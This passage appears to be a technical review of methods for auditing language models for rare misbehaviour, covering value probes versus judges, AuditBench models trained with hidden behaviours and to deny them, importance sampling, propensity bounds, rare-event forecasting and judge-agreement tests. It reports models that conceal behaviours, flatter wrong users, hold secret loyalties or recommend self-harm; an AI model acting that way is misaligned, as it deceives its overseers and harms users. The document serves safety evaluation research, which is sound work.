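The selectors also had little room to differ, because they kept four of every eight continuations. If the eight were independent draws from a normal distribution, a perfect selector would raise the average strength of those kept by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for keeping only the best one. Two selectors whose correlations with true strength were 0.5 and 0.7 would differ by only 0.15 standard deviations per turn, although such differences can build up over a conversation. The choice after the last turn has no effect, because the final judge scores all eight replies.

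Peak scores also can't exceed 1, which shrinks the differences on easy behaviours. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a probe would match a judge at picking the best reply out of thousands, where only the selector's highest scores matter.

The matched budget covers the tokens of the auditor and the target model but leaves out the 288 calls to the judge that guides the search. It would have been useful to compare the guided search with a random search that spent the money for those calls on more branches. Breadth alone gained 0.15 to 0.24, so the wider random search would quite possibly beat the judge at equal cost.

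### Reusing a small model's audits

Training a value probe requires conversations in which the behaviour appears at least sometimes. A well-behaved model produces few of them, and may produce none if the behaviour is too rare to appear in any branch. Jao and Lampinen therefore tested whether they could use audits of the 4B model to train probes for larger models.

They kept the old conversations and the judge's scores, and ran the conversations through the larger model to get its activations. They then fitted a new probe to those activations and the old scores. This needs no new samples or judge calls.

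On the 12B and 27B models, the transferred probes did as well as those trained on the models' own audits, with average differences of at most 0.011 and margins no wider than ±0.034. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, both kinds of transferred probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, and each beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours. The 31B test didn't include a judge as a selector or a probe trained on that model's own audits, so it shows only that the transferred probes are better than chance.

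All these models belong to the Gemma family, and transfer between families has not been tested. Probes also need access to activations, so they can't be used on models that are available only through a company's interface. For those models, an outside auditor has to rely on a judge, another text-based method, or random choice.

### Whether the probes learned the behaviour

Jao and Lampinen report that their probes put a random pair from a mixed set of turns in the right order more than 80% of the time (a C-index above 0.8). A probe could score well on this test by learning which scenarios tend to produce the behaviour, or that the behaviour appears late in conversations. The probes' lead over random choice in the beam search is stronger evidence than this score, because the search compares continuations from the same scenario at the same turn, where neither pattern helps.

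Probes can also learn shortcuts from how their training data was made. Earlier in the project, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes to distinguish conversations that show a behaviour from matched ones that don't. They made the matched conversations in four ways and tested each probe on data from all four.

| Source of the matched conversation | AUROC, data made the same way | Average AUROC, data made in other ways |
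|---|---|---|
| Another model writes the reply | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| The target model replies under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| The target model continues from an earlier turn again | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Small edits to the original reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The two probes with the best test results were useless on other data. One had apparently learned to recognise the other model's style, and the second had learned to recognise length. A probe trained on an equal mix of all four kinds of data averaged 0.72. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a probe works if that data comes from the same procedure as the training data.

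### What the probes cost

Probes use almost no compute, but a probe-guided audit still needs the final judge to score all 96 replies to find the peak. A judge-guided audit needs 384 judge calls in total, so probes reduce the number of calls by 75%.

The saving is large because the judge rereads the conversation on every call, which adds up to 78 turns of text by the twelfth turn. With three forecasts for each of eight continuations, the judge reads 3 × 8 × 78 = 1,872 turns. The auditor reads about 528 turns if it rereads the conversation before writing each candidate turn. The judge therefore reads far more than any other model in this kind of search, although providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

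Training the probes also takes judge calls, which the comparison leaves out. Jao and Lampinen don't give the number of training audits. If they used H audits for a behaviour, each with 96 scored replies, the training labels took 96 × H judge calls. Each probe-guided audit later saves 288 calls, so the savings match the calls used for labels after H/3 audits. With 30 training audits, that would take ten probe-guided audits, which is how many they ran for each combination in the main experiment.

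The training audits also need turns from the auditor and replies from the target model, which delays the break-even point. But they may also produce good examples of the behaviour, and researchers can reuse them for several models because of transfer. A value probe therefore makes most sense for someone who will audit many models for the same behaviour. For a one-off search, a judge needs only a written description and can start immediately.

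Judging could also have cost less with one call instead of three. Anthropic found that when the same judge scored the same Petri conversation twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the figure for the forecasts is 0.8 and the noise in each call is independent, the correlation between the judge's score and the truth can be at most 0.89 with one call and 0.96 with an average of three. A single call would therefore keep about 93% of the correlation with the truth at a third of the price.

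Mixing models may be a better use of money than repeating calls to one model. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat running one model several times. Averaging the scores of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. Jao and Lampinen tested only one judge as a selector, so their results don't show how the probes compare with a well-chosen pair of cheap judges.

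### What a peak score measures

No people labelled the replies, so the results show how well each method finds replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highly. The model was also instructed to give credit for moving towards the behaviour, so a peak of 0.8 may be a clear hit or a reply that comes close to one. The averages also don't show how often an audit found at least one clear hit. The 18 behaviours come from the default list of Bloom, another auditing tool. For Bloom, Anthropic reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, which is easier to interpret but also relies on a judge.

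Peak scores are also especially sensitive to false positives. If a judge gave an undeserved high score to 1% of replies, an audit with 96 replies would contain at least one such reply 62% of the time. These errors would raise the scores of every beam search, including the random one. They would favour the probes only if the probes had learned to steer towards conversations that the judge overrates, which is possible because the probes were trained on a judge's scores.

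The test on Gemma 4 31B is somewhat reassuring, because the probes still beat random choice by 0.11 with Claude Opus 4.8 doing the final scoring. But two Claude models may share mistakes. Anthropic compared five models as judges and found the highest correlation between two Claude models. It also found slight evidence that some judges favour their own family, with GPT-5 rating OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

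In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 guided the judge-guided search and Sonnet 4.6 scored it, so at least the same judge did not do both. This put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage to the probes, because it had to predict another judge's scores from written instructions, while the probes could learn from examples of judge scores. If Sonnet 4.6 also scored the training audits, the probes could have learned its particular preferences.

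### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on a judge's opinion of each reply by training a model to have a particular behaviour and then checking whether an audit discovers it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, using several training methods to instil 14 behaviours. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then gives ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model checks whether any guess is right, which is much simpler than rating a conversation.

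With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then ran Petri on each model with 106 scenarios and gave the agent access to the 50 conversations that Petri's judge rated as most concerning and bizarre. With these conversations, the agent succeeded in 30.9% of runs.

The average hides large differences between the 14 behaviours. The agent identified deference to users who are wrong, the running example of this report, in 41 of 64 runs with the selected conversations and in 17 of 64 without them. For a behaviour that involves withholding information when users might harm animals, the count fell from 60 to 37.

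Sheshadri and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. Most of Petri's default scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, but few of the hidden behaviours do. The agent also relied too much on the conversations it was given, and questioned the model about a third as often as before. The judge's general scores for concerning and bizarre content also seem to be a weakness, since a behaviour such as flattery is neither. The experiment used the first version of Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios, so repeating the experiment with it might give better results.

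More varied sampling helped much more than judge-selected conversations. Three tools had a helper model write many different prompts and returned all the replies to the agent. The agent succeeded 51.6% to 58.0% of the time with these tools, compared with about 35% when it had to write their inputs itself. This fits the finding that breadth explains most of the gain from beam search, although the benefit largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

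Five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour. The agent often failed to turn a correct clue into the right guess. Value probes avoid this problem because the search acts on their ranking automatically. Jao and Lampinen suggest testing value probes on models with known hidden behaviours, which would settle whether higher peak scores lead to more discoveries.

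### A small judge that saved nothing

A small judge trained for one purpose is another cheap selector, and it needs no activations. *2b scoring model flags out of domain misalignment* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a two-billion-parameter judge that costs as little as 1/3,000 of the price of calls to Claude Sonnet. Trained on examples of secure and insecure code, the judge could distinguish a model trained on insecure code from a control model by their answers to everyday safety questions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. However, it missed kinds of insecure code that were absent from its training data.

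In a follow-up experiment on LessWrong, AuditBench investigators run by Claude Sonnet had access to a retrained version of this judge. It was retrained on 413 examples scored by Sonnet 4.5. On new examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with Sonnet's and an AUROC of 0.77 for detecting whether a hidden behaviour had appeared.

The judge accounted for 0.01–0.02% of the estimated cost of a run, the investigator for 97–99%, and the model under study for most of the rest. These percentages are probably based on per-token prices rather than actual spending, because about $110 of the experiment's $520 went on renting hardware. Even so, the judge could save money only by shortening the investigation, and investigators took about 40 rounds with or without it.

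The investigators also rarely used the judge to choose between samples. In the first trial, 98% of the calls scored the single reply the investigator had just obtained, and the first call came about a quarter of the way through. By then the investigator usually had a hypothesis and used the judge to confirm it.

The second trial required investigators to use the judge early. Success rose from 48% to 60%, but the number of rounds increased from about 40 to 48 and the cost by 17%. The sample was small, and the 12-point gain could have been due to chance. The gain disappeared in a larger trial with 25 runs on each of five behaviours.

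In the larger trial, the judge's effect varied widely by behaviour. Investigators with the judge were significantly better at identifying a model that writes exploitable flaws into reward functions, which they often missed without it. They were significantly worse at identifying a model with a secret loyalty to Russia, which they usually found without it. Both behaviours had appeared in the judge's training data. For two behaviours that had not, success rates changed by +4 and −16 points, both within the margin of error of roughly 27 points for a comparison with 25 runs on each side.

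This outcome is consistent with the savings from value probes. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* notes that the auditor usually uses the most tokens in a Petri audit, because it reads the whole conversation at every turn while the judge reads it once at the end, so a cheaper judge saves little. In a judge-guided beam search, the judge does most of the reading, so replacing it saves more. A small judge might do better as the selector in such a search, where it could replace 288 expensive calls and would also work on models whose activations are unavailable.

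## Experiments on behaviours too rare to find by plain sampling

Some behaviours are so rare that an ordinary batch contains no hit to select. At a hit rate of one in 100,000, 1,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including a hit, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000 samples. In nearly every batch of 1,000, an accurate yes/no judge gives every sample the same score, so best-of-N returns a random reply. Screening doesn't help, because even a perfect heuristic needs 100,000 samples per hit on average. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also pass about 100 non-hits for every hit.

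In audits, beam search makes rare behaviours easier to find by steering the conversation towards them. Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Researchers can still calculate how often the unchanged model shows the behaviour.

### Sampling from a changed model

A proposal is a changed version of the model that shows the behaviour more often. The simplest change is to add a system prompt, such as an instruction to agree with whatever the user says. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, usually the average activation on replies with the behaviour minus the average on replies without it. Training changes the model's weights.

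A proposal produces hits with few samples, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose that in 10 of every million replies, the original model agrees that 18 − 12 = 5. In 8 of those it states the answer 5 bluntly, and in the other 2 it first works towards 6 and then backs down. A proposal gives the blunt answer in 40% of its samples and backs down in 1%. About 98% of its hits are therefore blunt, compared with 80% of the original model's.

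The correction is to weight each hit by its likelihood ratio, p/q, where p is the reply's probability under the original model and q its probability under the proposal. The original model's hit rate is then

h = average over the proposal's samples of (1 for a hit, 0 otherwise) × p/q.

If all replies of one kind have the same ratio, a blunt reply has a weight of 0.00002 and a backing-down reply has a weight of 0.0002. The average is 0.4 × 0.00002 + 0.01 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, which is correct. This method is called importance sampling. With 50 samples from the proposal, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 30%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million samples for the same precision.

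The ratios can also correct the proportions of replies in a collection of examples. Keeping every backing-down reply and one in ten blunt replies restores the true mix of 80 to 20.

The correction fails if the proposal rarely produces a common kind of hit. In the example, 50 samples contain no backing-down reply about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then usually too low. Xun and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, an accurate estimate takes about e^D/h_q samples, where h_q is the proposal's hit rate and D is the forward KL divergence from the true hits to the proposal's hits. Plain sampling takes a number of samples proportional to 1/h, so a proposal saves samples only if D is below about ln(h_q/h). If the proposal hits half the time and the original model hits once in 100,000 samples, that limit is 10.8 nats.

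Long replies make this limit harder to meet, because the ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the proposal does, the reply's weight is 1.1^50, or about 117. The calculation also requires every token's probability under both models, so it doesn't work for models whose provider doesn't reveal those probabilities.

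### The propensity bound

Rarity also makes it hard to train a model to write prompts that bring out a behaviour. If the reward is a judge's verdict on the replies, almost every prompt scores zero, so the model has little to learn from. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a smoother reward called the propensity bound, developed at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The bound uses samples from a separate proposal model. According to Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it gives a lower limit on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy a written criterion.

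For one prompt, the bound can take the form

log E_p[exp(λS)] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q],

where S is the judge's score for a reply and λ is a positive constant. E_p is an average over the original model's replies, and E_q an average over the proposal's.

The derivation has two steps. The likelihood-ratio correction first turns the average on the left into one over the proposal's samples:

E_p[exp(λS)] = E_q[exp(λS) × p/q].

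The second step is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The numbers 1 and 100, for example, average 50.5, whose logarithm is 3.9, while their logarithms average only 2.3. Applied to the right-hand side, the inequality gives

log E_q[exp(λS) × p/q] ≥ E_q[log(exp(λS) × p/q)] = E_q[λS + log p − log q].

The term λS rewards replies the judge scores highly. The term log p rewards replies the original model would plausibly write, which penalises a proposal that gets high scores with gibberish. The term −log q rewards variety, because it is small when the proposal concentrates on a few replies.

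The effect of −log q is easiest to see with an all-or-nothing score and a proposal that writes only hits. Subtracting λ from both sides and letting λ grow without limit gives log h ≥ E_q[log p − log q]. If the proposal always writes the same reply, and the original model writes that reply with probability 10^−8, the lower bound on h is 10^−8. If the proposal spreads its samples evenly over 100 replies that each have this probability under the original model, each has q = 0.01, and the bound rises to 10^−6.

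The reward is smoother than a pass/fail verdict because log p changes long before the original model produces a hit. Suppose one prompt has a hit rate of 10^−9 and another 10^−5. A thousand replies to either would almost certainly all fail, so verdicts alone wouldn't distinguish the two prompts. But if the same proposal replies are 10,000 times likelier under the second prompt, its bound is 9.2 nats higher. A graded judge adds information by giving partial credit for replies that come close.

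λ sets how much improbability a higher score is worth, and a low value can defeat the purpose. At a hit rate of one in 100,000, a proposal that exactly matches the behaviour posterior makes the right-hand side λ − 11.5. Leaving the model unchanged makes it almost zero. With an all-or-nothing score, λ must therefore exceed 11.5 before it pays to produce only hits.

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the proposal to the ideal proposal, whose probabilities are proportional to p × exp(λS). A low bound can therefore mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal is poor, and two prompts are hard to compare if the proposal suits one better than the other. The bound also doesn't remove the judge's errors, since a proposal can raise S by producing replies that the judge overrates.

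Schwettmann reports that training with this reward uncovered a prompt in which an anxious, depressed user asks for help, to which Qwen responds by recommending self-harm. This example shows that the method can find serious behaviour, but not how often real users would write a similar prompt.

### A billion labelled replies

Testing proposals properly requires knowing what the true hits look like. For their benchmark, PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues collected these hits by sampling one billion replies of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They searched every reply for fixed strings or regular expressions (text patterns) to label seven behaviours: em dashes, Chinese characters, profanity, mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins, phrasing of the type "it's not X, it's Y", and a word repeated three times in a row. These behaviours stand in for more harmful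 ones. Labelling them takes almost no compute and avoids the mistakes a judge could make.

Pairing 20 prompts with seven behaviours gives 140 combinations, of which 108 had at least 500 hits. For each behaviour, Xun and colleagues chose the combinations with the lowest, median and highest hit rates, giving 21 tasks with hit rates from about 10^−5 to 10^−1. They withheld 250 hits per task from the methods and used them to measure forward KL.

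The benchmark measures the compute used to build a proposal by counting inferences. An inference is generating one reply, calculating one reply's probability, or processing one reply in a training step. A finished proposal must produce hits in at least 10% of its samples and use no more than two inferences per sample. The benchmark caps each reply's contribution to forward KL at 50 nats, which keeps the score finite. A proposal that misses the 10% threshold gets a forward KL of 50 nats, the score of a fallback that always returns the same hit, written by a language model.

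System prompts and steering take little compute but stop improving at about 10^5 inferences. Fine-tuning on true hits keeps improving and catches up with them after about 10^6 inferences. The differences are obvious in the replies to the prompt "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", where the target behaviour is profanity and the hit rate is 0.0056%.

| Proposal | Inferences to build | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Example of a hit |
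|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on true hits | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 | Explains the idiom, using one swear word |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 | Swears at the user and ignores the question |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 | Strings together fragments of words |

A reverse KL of 25 nats means that a typical hit from the system prompt is about 70 billion times likelier under the proposal than among true hits. That factor builds up over the whole reply, however, and over 50 tokens it averages only about 1.6 per token. The proposal saves samples on this task only if its forward KL is below a limit of at most 9.8 nats, and its forward KL is well above that. Even if the selected prompt easily makes the model swear, it is therefore a poor basis for estimating the hit rate.

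Fine-tuning gives much more faithful hits, but it needs true hits from plain sampling to train on. On this task, building the fine-tuned proposal takes as much compute as drawing 3.7 million plain samples, which would contain about 210 hits, all exact draws from the behaviour posterior. Fine-tuning therefore makes sense only if someone needs more hits than that. On a task with a hit rate of 10^−5 and a budget of one million inferences, a quarter of the budget goes to training, and the rest yields only about seven or eight hits to train on.

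Fine-tuning does more than memorise those hits, however. In runs with about one million inferences or more, the fine-tuned model had lower KL in both directions on every task than a control that only repeated the training examples.

Xun and colleagues also tested five earlier training methods designed to avoid this computation. These methods sample from the proposal while training it, so hits should become more common as it improves. Almost all of them had higher KL in both directions than plain fine-tuning with the same compute. They did worst on the tasks with the rarest behaviours, where they found few hits to learn from. A proposal that starts as the original model has the same problem as the judge, because nearly every label is "no".

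Steering's success depended more on which behaviour was targeted than on how rare it was. Steering always passed the 10% threshold for em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters, and never for mentions of ChatGPT or goblins, or for contrastive phrasing. The vector has to correspond to something the model can be pushed towards at every token. That may be harder when the behaviour is mentioning one particular thing, though Xun and colleagues don't test this explanation.

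Mixing a proposal model with the original model helped every method tested. For a chosen number of tokens at the start of the reply, each token is sampled from a weighted average of the two models' next-token probabilities, and the original model then writes the rest. Mixing lowered KL in both directions, presumably because once a reply has begun in an unusual way, the original model can finish it naturally without further pressure.

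The benchmark's main weakness is its simplicity, so Xun and colleagues added two behaviours that only a judge could label: claiming to have a physical body and encouraging suicide. For these, the same small model's replies could run to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main tasks, even though the hit rates of 0.086% and 0.022% were not especially low. For encouraging suicide, an explicit instruction never reached the 10% threshold. Longer replies have larger KL, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on the main tasks, but they give no reason to expect the methods to work better on realistic behaviour.

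### Choosing among candidate prompts

A language model can write thousands of candidate system prompts, but someone must then choose one without knowing what the true hits look like. Xun and colleagues drew 16 replies with each candidate and compared four signals for ranking the prompts. The best signal, EB-JC, comes from Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), whose *WeirdChat* catalogues over 1,300 unexpected behavioural patterns elicited by automated techniques.

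| Signal | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of the candidate's replies that are hits | How often the proposal hits |
| IWAE | Log of the average likelihood ratio, counting non-hits as zero | ln h, usually too low for a poor proposal |
| CE | Weighted average of log q over hits from all candidates | Forward KL, with the sign reversed and up to a constant |
| EB-JC | ln(hit rate) + average of (log p − log q) over the candidate's hits, adjusted for small numbers | ln h minus reverse KL |

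Choosing a prompt by its hit rate can favour unrepresentative hits, because the hit rate is calculated without p. Suppose the first of two prompts tells the model to agree with everything. All 16 replies are hits, but they gush in a way the original model almost never would, and their average log p − log q is −30. The second prompt describes a nervous young user. Only 4 of its 16 replies are hits, but those 4 are hesitant and natural, with an average of −12.

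The first prompt has a hit rate of 100% and the second has 25%, so choosing by hit rate picks the first. Without the adjustment for small numbers, EB-JC scores the first prompt 0 − 30 = −30 and the second ln(0.25) − 12 = −13.4, so it picks the second. The second prompt needs four times as many samples per hit, but this is worthwhile because its hits are much closer to the real ones.

The formula works because the average of log p − log q over a proposal's hits equals ln h − ln h_q − reverse KL, where h_q is the proposal's hit rate. Adding ln h_q cancels that term, and ln h is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on reverse KL. This is the all-or-nothing form of the propensity bound.

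The adjustment moves each candidate's average towards the average for all candidates, and moves it further when the candidate has fewer hits. Suppose the overall average is −25 and counts as much as four hits. A candidate with 3 hits averaging −10 then moves to −18.6, and one with 16 hits averaging −15 moves to −17. After the logarithm of each hit rate is added, the first candidate scores −20.2 and the second −17, so the second is chosen. Without the adjustment, the first would have been chosen. In practice the adjustment hardly changed KL and mainly raised the hit rate of the chosen prompt.

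On all 108 combinations, EB-JC had the lowest KL in both directions whenever there was more than one candidate. IWAE came second and the hit rate last. CE was compared only on the 21 tasks, where EB-JC also did best. CE depends on sharing hits among candidates. When Xun and colleagues calculated it from each candidate's own hits, it did about as badly as choosing by hit rate. That makes sense, because a candidate's own hits include no examples of the kinds it misses.

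EB-JC has the same limitation, because reverse KL is barely affected by missing kinds of hit. Sampling from a mixture of 16 of the best prompts instead of one partly corrects this. Different prompts produce different kinds of hit, so the mixture had lower forward KL, with about the same reverse KL.

Better proposals also gave better estimates of the hit rate. With 960 samples each, the best prompt methods were off by an average of 3 to 4.5 nats (a factor of 20 to 90). Fine-tuning at the largest budget reduced the error to 1.4 nats (a factor of about four). Most proposals that needed more than 960 samples for an accurate estimate gave one that was too low. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the model look safer than it is.

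### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When many people use a model, some send prompts that no tester tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst of these prompts are to produce a rare behaviour. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they study how the maximum probability grows with the number of prompts.

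Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that −ln(−ln Q(n)) should rise linearly with ln n for large n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set and extend it to larger n.

On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10^−6 of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The factor is 4/6, so the forecast for one in 10,000 is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 it is 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably not produce the behaviour, yet some users among 100,000 would have a prompt that produces it about once in 60 attempts.

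The main experiments covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To avoid sampling huge numbers of replies, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability p of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores −ln(−ln p).

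The probability of one specific answer is easy to calculate but misses every other wording. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time. This test is more realistic, but it works only if some prompts in the test set produce hits. At elicitation probabilities near 10^−5, 500 replies per prompt would almost always contain no hits, so there would be no line to fit. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure such probabilities.

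Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. In one experiment, the tester could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a model costing 10 to 100 times as much. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was usually better. When the two results differed by a factor of over 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

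All these tests assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks that assumption. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test sets, so a forecast for billions of real prompts would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

### Estimating rates without first finding hits

Fine-tuning, steering and most earlier proposals need examples of the behaviour, which take many samples to collect when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues train a proposal without any examples. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's weights to increase a surrogate, a quantity that rises smoothly as the behaviour becomes more likely. A separate yes-or-no test still determines whether an output counts as the behaviour.

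If the behaviour is writing a certain word, the surrogate can be the log-probability of that word, averaged over all positions in the reply. This number can improve even if the model never writes the word. A judge's verdict cannot serve as the surrogate, because it is zero for nearly every sample and gives no direction for changing the weights.

High recall matters more than high precision in a surrogate. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate for the delete command alone would also favour failed attempts, which only waste samples. Missing some route to the deletion is worse, because the proposal may then almost never take that route, and the estimate will be too low.

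Pushing the surrogate too hard makes the proposal repeat a few easy hits. The variance of the estimated hit rate shows why this is harmful:

variance / h² = (1/N) × [(1 − h_q)/h_q + χ²/h_q],

where N is the number of samples and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal covers the true hits. In the example with blunt and backing-down replies, h_q is 41% and χ² is 1.30. The two terms are 1.4 and 3.2, so uneven coverage causes more than two thirds of the variance. Raising the hit rate further would do little good unless coverage also improved.

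Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model, equal to the reverse KL at every token. They adjust its strength during training using the effective sample size, calculated from the weights w = p/q of a batch of B samples as a share of the batch:

(Σw)² / (B × Σw²).

The share is 1 if all weights are equal. If one weight out of 100 is 100 times as large as each of the others, the share falls to 0.04. When the share drops below a target, the penalty becomes stronger. This check can still miss a kind of hit that the proposal never produced, because that kind adds no large weight to the batch.

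The experiments used over 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Plain sampling would take about 10^11 replies to measure a probability of 10^−9 to within 10%. To get reliable reference values, Yang and colleagues mostly chose events in which a particular token appears somewhere in the reply. They added up the model's probability of writing the token at each position where it had not yet appeared, so even replies without the token contributed to the reference value.

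For token events rarer than 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute for training. After training, estimates from GPT-2 with 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

How far this result applies to real misbehaviour depends on the surrogate. Xun and colleagues left out of their benchmark any method that needs a graded signal, arguing that someone has to design the signal carefully for each behaviour and that most real behaviours either happen or don't. Yang and colleagues reply in effect that a useful surrogate need only be related to the behaviour, and they report preliminary evidence that broader surrogates can work, though with larger errors. Their main tests used an almost ideal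 surrogate, the log-probability of the token that defined the event, so the 800-fold gain is probably close to a best case. The probability of "5" would be a reasonable surrogate for agreement with a false claim, but a surrogate for subtle flattery is harder to think of.

Neither approach works without access to the model's probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and replies. Their method, RARETRAP, estimates how often prompts from a defined distribution lead to severe behaviour, given a score for severity. It reaches the rare cases in stages:

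1. Draw a batch of prompts, score the replies, and keep the highest-scoring fraction.
2. Make small random changes to the kept prompts in a way that preserves the original distribution, and accept only changes whose replies still score above the cutoff.
3. Raise the cutoff and repeat until enough replies reach the target severity.

The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage and the fraction of the final batch that reaches the target. If each of three stages keeps 10% and 40% of the final batch reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04%. With batches of 100, this takes about 400 replies, whereas 400 plain samples would have only a 15% chance of including a hit. But the new prompts are derived from a few earlier ones, so they are less informative than the same number of independent prompts.

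Eshra and colleagues used the method to search for excessively long replies from ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for repetitive replies from the open-weight models. They found severe cases in every model, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method improves on Iterative Unalignment because it works on commercial models without access to their internals. It also measures a different risk, since it varies the prompts and always uses greedy decoding, while Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and vary the reply.

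Each prompt starts as a random vector, which a fixed formula converts into the nearest tokens of another language model. This makes the distribution of prompts exact and reproducible, but the weakness is that the prompts are unlikely to resemble what people write. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They also found that these probabilities vary substantially with the language model that supplies the tokens.

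Length and repetition suit the method because a program can score them on a continuous scale. A yes-or-no judge would give every reply in the first batch the same score, leaving no higher-scoring fraction to keep. A judge that grades partial agreement could supply intermediate scores, but it would need one call per reply, and the scores would help only if selecting replies that partly agree makes the full behaviour more likely.

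## Tests of judges against human labels and known answers

A judge is useful for selection only if it can rank samples for the same prompt. Most tests of judges instead report a single figure for how well scores agree with human labels across a whole data set, and a judge with a high figure can still select badly.

### Why overall agreement can mislead

Suppose a model nearly always corrects a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5, but nearly always agrees with another user who gets a historical date wrong. A judge that scored every reply to the first user 10 and every reply to the second 90 would agree closely with human labels across both prompts, but it could never pick out the rare reply that accepts 18 − 12 = 5.

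Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring reply recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick. This method found the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

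The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better replies than others, which GPT-5 could partly detect. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation therefore splits into two parts:

overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × correlation of prompt averages + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation.

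The within-prompt part is 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, about an eighth of the total. GPT-5's overall correlation would have been about 0.41 if it had been unable to rank replies to the same prompt at all, and only 0.63 with a perfect within-prompt correlation.

Easy test cases also make a judge look better. Landesberg's data included one deliberately unhelpful reply per prompt, which the main test left out. Adding those replies raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other four replies. Similarly, a sycophancy judge might easily separate gushing agreement from firm correction but still fail to rank the hesitant replies in between.

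Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

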